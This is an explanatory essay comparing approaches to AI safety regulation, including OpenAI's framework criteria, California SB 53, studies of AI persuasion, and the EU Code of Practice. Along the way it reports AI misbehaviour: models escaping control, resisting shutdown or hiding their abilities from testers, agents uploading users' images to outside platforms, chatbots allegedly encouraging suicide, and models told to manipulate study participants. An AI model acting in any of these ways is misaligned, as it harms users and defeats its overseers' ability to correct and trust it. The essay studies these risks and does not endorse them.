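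The objection is therefore about who writes the rule, and it applies equally to property lists. Under the AI Act, the recruitment firm chooses its own 5-point limit and checks its own tool against it. A parliament could set that limit and the threshold for biological weapons without changing the form of either.

Control over vocabulary matters too. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, including threats to individuals and communities. Many critics of the term's narrower usage applauded. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was less satisfied because the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

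### Is safety in the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that testers usually cannot tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Unlike most of the objections so far, this one would still apply if better people wrote better thresholds.

The critics' clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. The email itself is ordinary, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory work, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

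Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenders should work mainly at the places where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would keep adversarial testing as an early warning that gives defenders time to prepare. They would have outsiders run it, because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model may discover a danger that it can't remove and would be better off not knowing about.

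They say the claim is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They also say that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse those requests.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, accepts about half the argument. It says that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A threshold based on the model can trigger protections outside it. Anthropic's main safeguard for Claude Opus 4, for example, was a set of separate classifiers, backed up by monitoring of conversations. The criticism still applies to the trigger itself, because it does not depend on who can use the model.

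This is an objection to the form, and property lists handle it better, though not completely, because they usually apply to a system in a particular use. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reviews several frameworks, including NIST's, and criticises some of them for focusing narrowly on technical systems and often on models. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, had already called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. For the pathogen question, that would include the companies that make DNA to order and the hospitals that would have to spot an outbreak. According to the Australian National University's record of their article, they thought only this approach could limit both current and potential dangers.

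### Fair, accurate and dangerous

Fairness and accuracy are desirable in the recruitment tool, but they would make the chat page more dangerous if it gave every user equally correct instructions for growing a pathogen.

Critics who worry about catastrophe think property lists and product rules were designed for a different kind of problem. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that many proposed policies "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities" of building powerful AI safely. For example, product rules mostly take effect when someone sells a product, but someone could steal a model's weights before its developer has sold anything.

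Bengio and colleagues set out the fullest version of this case. The 25 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, first circulated their paper in October 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. They observe that larger models can develop abilities that nobody programmed, and that developers often discover these only after release. Because nobody knows how fast AI will progress, they want policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it is slow. Developers would have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments would need the power to license the most capable systems, restrict their autonomy, or halt their development until adequate protections were ready.

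The paper does not discuss property lists, but its argument implies two criticisms of them. A list sets the same requirements for weak and strong models, and it does not name a finding that obliges anyone to stop. The second criticism is often overstated, since the EU's guidelines say a system should not go ahead if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, and the AI Act bans some uses outright. But neither the guidelines nor the Act's rules for high-risk systems specify which test result should end a training run.

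A property list cannot scale its duties to a model's abilities without becoming, in effect, a set of thresholds.

Supporters of lists can find a good answer in the same paper. Bengio and colleagues say that current tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A duty that depends on finding such an ability fails without anyone noticing when testers miss it, whereas an unconditional duty to monitor a system, log its use and protect it against attack still applies. The paper proposes a large safety margin, which makes a threshold work a little more like a rule for everybody.

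### Three disagreements in one argument

Both camps tend to argue at once about how likely each harm is, which harm deserves priority, and which kind of rule would reduce it. They can agree on one of these questions and still disagree on the others.

Suppose two officials accept that the recruitment tool costs 300 women a year a place on a shortlist. They also agree that the chat page carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is:

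0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 per year

The two officials now agree on the likelihoods, but they may still disagree about where to send their one spare inspector. One stresses that the 300 women are certain to lose out and that an inspector could help them this year. The other stresses that an epidemic cannot be undone. More data would not settle the disagreement, because they are weighing different kinds of loss.

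Two people who agree that preventing an epidemic comes first can still disagree about which policy to use. One might want a capability threshold for the model, while the other might prefer to check the customers of companies that make DNA.

These distinctions clarify much of the dispute. DAIR disputed both the likelihood and the priority of the dangers described in the letter. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the policy instrument, so evidence that a model helps attackers does not refute their argument. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, attacked the broader definition on the grounds that preventing human extinction is obviously different from correcting how an image generator depicts car mechanics. He is right that the problems are different, but that doesn't determine how much money each should get.

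### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is partly about what people worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this part in three preregistered online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

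Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from distorting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

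The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings changed. The adjusted P value measures how surprising a change would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

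| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a fall, which narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the third study. A non-significant result is weak evidence by itself, as the recruitment firm's first test showed, but the third study's result is fairly precise. Its published figures for impact imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one of 0.42 points. Participants in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms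 than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

Reading five alarming headlines does not seem to make people forget about biased algorithms. But critics were mostly worried about research budgets, company staff and regulators' time, which the experiments did not measure. These resources are limited, whereas a person can become more worried about everything at once. The experiments also recorded opinions immediately after a single reading, not after years of coverage.

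There is less evidence about budgets. Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. This fits the critics' account, but companies might have cut those teams anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope in 2026, but it left bias and privacy to other assessments. The distraction claim is therefore doubtful for public opinion and largely untested for institutions.

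People on both sides of the debate have rejected the choice between addressing present harms and addressing emerging ones. Bengio and colleagues wrote that dealing with both was not a question of "either/or", and Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the harms divide so neatly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or permanent collapse. On the decisive route, which is the familiar one, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes collapse.

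She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

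Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that none was as interconnected as today's, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted the whole world. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts the complexity but treats it as a reason to build better monitoring. Neither reply shows that the accumulative route is likely. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves computer simulations of it to future work.

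Even as a possibility, though, it shows a weakness that both kinds of rule share. A tester compares one model with a threshold, and an auditor checks one system against a list. If 40 employers use hiring tools built on the same model, each tool could pass with its 3-point gap while the same applicants lose out 40 times. Neither the tester nor the auditor is responsible for adding up those losses. Similarly, a threshold for cyberattacks might catch the final attack in her story, but it would not register the decline that made the attack fatal.

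Kasirzadeh proposes two kinds of oversight. For the decisive route, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she proposes a network of bodies, each monitoring one sector and sharing data with the others, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread from bank to bank. She concedes that it is still unclear how to recognise when accumulated harm becomes critical.

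Research on AI safety was already broader than the public debate suggested. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for work up to 1 November 2023, added papers by following citations, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails on messy or unusual data. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety, but say they do not mean to diminish concerns about extinction.

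The review's search method probably exaggerates this a little. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of routine work on accuracy, and the main search left out the online forums and unpublished papers where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The terms did not include "fair" or "bias", and none of the eight types is discrimination. The review is therefore stronger evidence that the field cares about reliability than that it cares about the people DAIR had in mind.

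*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and says people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns misinformation or human extinction. The principle is hard to fault, but the two officials with one inspector would still have to decide what counts as merit. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* is more practical. It proposes compulsory baseline safeguards, including tests of robustness against attack, for any system that affects safety or rights. It also proposes a confidential incident database like the one used in aviation to record near misses. Such a database could include both a skewed shortlist and a chat filter that nearly failed, without anyone first having to decide which was worse.

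## From April 2025: Harms below every capability threshold

A developer that writes a frontier safety policy has to decide which dangers are bad enough to get a threshold. OpenAI explained how it decides in April 2025, in the second version of its policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability, which means testing major new models for it and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

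- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** the same people could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
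- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met all five criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, which the beta version had tracked, to a "research category", partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. It also removed persuasion from the framework.

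OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criteria they failed. It argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for recording where media came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the rest to OpenAI's Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

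Under the beta framework, a "high" score for persuasion after safeguards would have blocked a release. OpenAI would no longer assess persuasion before release, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

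### Fifty people in one incident

That September, California set a legal threshold for catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information publicly available in a similar form elsewhere does not count. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

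OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 to meet its obligations under this law and the EU's Code of Practice, uses nearly the same figures. It covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, but leaves out serious injuries. These figures are only part of its definition of a systemic risk, which introduces them with the word "including".

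California's threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands, but its "single incident" requirement makes it harder to reach for harms that happen to one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week, the total would pass 50 within a year, but each death would be a separate incident. OpenAI's 2025 definition does not specify whether separate cases can be added together, so in principle it might cover a harm that California's excludes.

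The state's reporting rules set a lower threshold in places. For example, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person. Not every company sets a minimum size of harm, either. METR observes that Nvidia's and Cohere's policies do not focus solely on catastrophe.

### Four harms and five criteria

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to four harms. OpenAI has not published an assessment like this, and some of the entries are debatable. The "severe" column uses the company's definition, while the other columns apply to each harm at its actual scale.

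| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory screening of job applicants | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Severity and novelty |
| A chatbot's part in a user's self-harm | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Severity |
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Severity |
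| Slow mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No | Speed and reversibility |

The recruitment firm can measure its shortlisting gap quite precisely, but the gap causes no deaths, and employers discriminated long before 2021. A rejected applicant loses the job immediately, although a court can award compensation later.

Suicide is irremediable. Testers can count how often a chatbot responds badly to a distressed user in a scripted conversation, but this measures the chatbot's propensity to respond badly, which may not predict what happens to a particular person over months of use. Only the severity criterion clearly excludes this harm. The same is true of fake sexual images. A victim may never get every copy removed, and although someone with photo-editing software could already make such images in 2021, they couldn't do it in seconds at almost no cost.

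Persuasion is the hardest to classify. Its effects build up gradually, and people have time to respond. The severity criterion also counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses. A foreign government could swing an election without causing any of these, and the framework cannot measure that damage. The catastrophe by accumulation that Kasirzadeh describes could eventually kill thousands, but only through a long chain of other causes.

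### Persuasion, measured

OpenAI's decision came before the best evidence on how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and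 AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had since practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

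The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect on their opinions had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation.

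These results weaken two possible reasons for leaving persuasion out. Researchers can measure it, and a model that outperforms world champions and works at any hour is arguably something new. But the results support a third reason, that a change of opinion is not irremediable if it mostly fades within a year. However, a campaign needs that change to last only until polling day, and an election is hard to reverse.

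None of the experiments shows that AI could swing an election. Participants were paid and spent a median of about 14 minutes in conversation, conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues caution a campaign would struggle to reproduce. A change of a few points on an agreement scale is also not the same as a change in votes.

### Google DeepMind draws the line elsewhere

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own policy. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the addition among the policy's strengths. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's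 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) separates rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. A model that wins an argument with 37 accurate facts would be using rational persuasion, but its behavior would be harder to classify if a third of those facts were false.

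The company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It explicitly told models to manipulate participants, for example over simulated investments or dietary supplements. It measured how often the models tried manipulative tactics and how often they changed people's minds. The models were least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one field did not predict success in another.

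This makes it difficult to set a single threshold. A model might be dangerously good at manipulating investors but poor at manipulating patients. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also disputes the assumption that more attempts at manipulation produce more harm, so counting manipulative messages would not be enough. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that models' rankings changed from one task to the next. Google DeepMind's reference to specific contexts partly deals with this variation, but each context then needs its own tests. King still called the threshold "exploratory" six months after the company introduced it.

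OpenAI used the same word in 2026, when it brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Both companies think the risk belongs on a list, but they disagree about whether a pre-release test can provide any useful information about it.

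### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations handle the risks of new technology, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that nobody is properly responsible for. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He discloses that he wrote the paper by reworking a draft from Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

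Maynard identifies four factors that determine which risks a company keeps in its own policy: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how much that response would hurt its competitive position. The first two are among OpenAI's published criteria. The other two are his inference, and companies are unlikely to disclose that they left out a risk because addressing it would help a competitor.

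Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those regulators choose for it. His main example is persuasion, which was on OpenAI's list for sixteen months, disappeared, and came back in May 2026 in a document the company wrote for regulators. He argues that it came back because regulators had started to influence the list, and he sees little evidence that the danger suddenly grew in the meantime.

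The sequence of documents supports him. Manipulation is one of the risks the EU Code specifies, and OpenAI wrote the new document partly to comply with that Code. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. It added manipulation to its own policy, which suggests a company can adopt such a risk by choice, but it did so two months after the EU published the Code.

Companies can reply that a narrow policy was never supposed to cover everything, so a weapons policy need not address hiring bias. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its severity bar, and that the high bar ensures the worst risks get enough attention. Google DeepMind likewise presents its framework as a complement to other Google practices. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion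 is vaguer than a weapons risk and hard to test before release.

That is a good answer only if the other rules exist and work.

### Do other rules cover them?

Discriminatory screening is the harm the law covers best on paper, because anti-discrimination law applies whether or not an employer uses software. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a man is suing a software supplier, claiming that its screening tools helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software discriminates. But most rejected applicants never learn how a tool scored them, and the AI Act's duties for such tools do not apply until December 2027.

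For self-harm, the main recourse so far has been the courts. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. The cases are among the earliest tests of whether companies are liable for such harm. If the families win, developers will have a strong financial reason to change their products. But a family can sue only after someone has died or nearly died, and to win it must prove what part the chatbot played.

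In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require developers to test whether their models will produce such images. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images of women and children that users had made with its chatbot, Grok. The numerical limits in xAI's frontier policy do not cover such images.

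Harms outside these four can fall below the thresholds too. OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Such uploads are a matter for privacy law and the company's own controls, and are very unlikely to kill 50 people. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models.

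Most of these rules apply after someone has been hurt, and they usually depend on a victim or an official to act. This suits harms that a court can put right, but it is a poor fit for a suicide, which cannot be undone. A suicide fails OpenAI's test because it is one death.

Mass persuasion has the weakest coverage of the four. A voter who changed her mind after a conversation with a chatbot has no obvious injury to take to court, and may not know that anyone was trying to influence her. OpenAI's ban on political manipulation binds its customers, but terms of service will not deter a government running a covert influence campaign. OpenAI therefore has to catch these campaigns, and outsiders mostly learn of the ones it finds and chooses to report. Maynard grants that OpenAI's internal work on persuasion was real. He objects that when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, it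 also removed the published thresholds and any response it had committed to in advance, so outsiders had no promise to hold it to.

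## July 2025: How the EU Code of Practice combines the two

The European Union combined parts of both approaches in one document. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. Independent experts wrote the Code, and around 1,000 people took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Between the first draft and the final text, the experts twice changed the rules on whether developers had to look for discrimination.

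### From six risks to four

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft listed six systemic risks. Four matched the usual subjects of company policies: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The other two were large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, thought even this list gave too much weight to remote dangers. In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), it argued that the most likely source of large-scale harm was careless commercial use, such as faulty AI-written code that brings down a critical service. It understood why the experts had picked subjects that large developers already worked on, since those developers would be more willing to sign. It accepted that concern about discrimination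 was well grounded, but questioned how anyone could measure discrimination in a model without knowing how people would use it.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published on 11 March, cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination moved to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with threats to privacy, sexual images of children, and sexual images of adults made without their consent. A developer had to assess one of these only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The experts stressed that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but they thought other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems and the EU's laws on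 data protection and online platforms.

### "Specific to" what?

The term "high-impact capabilities" comes from the AI Act, which uses it for two purposes, the first being to decide which models the rules cover. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51 presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, for example because it has very many users. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's advice to use compute only as a first filter. In a statement reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the work on safety gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model the rules cover.

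The second purpose is to define the risks themselves. Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
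- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the firms that build on its model to their customers.

The dispute was mostly about the first feature. On a narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it arises because the model is so advanced. A developer could then leave out discrimination, because a much weaker model could also score CVs unfairly. On a broad reading, a risk is systemic if the harm is characteristic of models this powerful and widely used, even if weaker models can cause it too.

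The Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT) *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued for the broad reading a week after the draft appeared. CDT objected that the experts had set two tests when one was enough. A model had to be powerful enough for the rules to cover it, and each risk also had to be traced back to that power. CDT pointed out that recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models could pose. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duties of its own, so it cannot remove the word "specific" from the definition. But recital 110 makes it hard to believe that legislators wanted that word to exclude discrimination altogether.

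CDT also made an argument that holds under the narrow reading. It cited research which found that larger language models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If a bias grows as models become more capable, a developer cannot easily claim that the bias is unrelated to capability.

The experts' other reason, that existing laws already covered these harms, was only partly right. CDT noted that the EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A system built on a powerful model may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. Even if it falls within them, its provider must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or the information it supplies. The recruitment firm cannot retrain the model behind its tool. CDT slightly overstates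 this gap, since the firm can test its shortlists, correct the scores or buy a different model. But those fixes don't help other firms that build on the same model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Setting safety standards for an engine makes more sense than separately certifying every car that contains it. This is a good argument for checking models for defects that every product would inherit. It is weaker for a shortlisting gap, which depends on the job and the applicants as well as the model.

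### Two letters to the Commission

On 25 March, negotiators of the AI Act published a letter of protest to the Commission. They included the European Parliament's rapporteur, who had led its work on the Act, and a representative of the Spanish presidency of the Council. 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe and others followed with a second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. It quoted the legislators' view that systemic risks are significant by nature and need no further narrowing by severity.

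The civil-society groups said the change would let developers choose which rights to consider, when they should be investigating what their models might do. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected, so they would have no reason to report one it had missed. Firms that build products on these models would have to find the problems themselves, and developers could refuse to share information about risks they had never assessed.

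The groups also answered an argument in the experts' explainer that compliance would be easier if the Code resembled the safety policies many companies already had. According to the letter, only one of the policies cited in the explainer tried to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The groups feared that the experts were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". That is a guess about motives, though Hugging Face had independently noticed the same incentive in the first draft.

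### What changed in the final text

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers systemic risk. The table compares it with the third draft. The table's entry on an unacceptable tier in the draft follows CDT's description.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
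|---|---|---|
| Risks to fundamental rights | Assess them if they are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Always search for them, then apply a similar filter |
| What defines a risk tier | Capabilities, harmful outcomes, scenarios, expected harm, or a mixture | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
| A tier the developer calls unacceptable | Required for each of the four main risks | Not required, but the developer must explain how it uses its tiers |
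| Estimates of risk | In numbers where possible | In numbers or in words |

The critics won a requirement that developers consider discrimination when they search for risks, and that they tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how they carried out the search. But the critics did not get discrimination back on the list of risks that every developer must test for, where it had been in the November draft.

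The change in the second row brought the Code closer to a frontier safety policy. An outcome threshold like Meta's might have been enough by itself under the draft's definition, but the final text requires a description of what the model can do for every tier.

### Finding the risks

A company that signs the chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, similar to a frontier safety policy, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it puts a model on the market, it must identify and analyse each of the model's systemic risks and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

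Samwald and colleagues set out two routes for identifying risks. One is an open search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and threats to democratic processes. It must also consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office.

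The other route is a fixed list of four risks that every developer must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes an attack or accident with such materials much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
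- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

A risk found through the open search still has to pass a filter in Appendix 1.2. The filter's three "essential characteristics" repeat the three features in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics". A risk looks more systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

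OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability also include speed and irreversibility, but not reach or knock-on effects, which favour the widespread, gradual harms that OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude. The appendix also sets no minimum number of deaths. It doesn't say how many of the six characteristics a risk should have or how much each one counts, but a risk that lacks one of the three essential characteristics doesn't qualify even if it has all six.

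### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each risk on its list, the developer writes scenarios for how the risk could come about and tests the model. The Code requires testers to draw out at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could, and to guard against the model hiding its abilities. It suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer has looked for qualified testers and found none.

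The developer must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. These estimates are very uncertain, but the Code lets developers express them in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", as well as in numbers. Using words is probably realistic for an epidemic, but a regulator who reads two such reports cannot tell whether both companies mean the same thing by "unlikely".

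Measure 4.1 sets out the Code's version of a capability threshold, the systemic risk tier. Tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do. They can also include propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the developer's model has not yet reached.

For the imagined chat model, the tiers for biological weapons might look like this:

1. The model helps a beginner no more than a search engine does.
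2. With the model's advice, a beginner has more than a 10% chance of making the weapon.
3. The model can help an expert design a weapon worse than any that exists.

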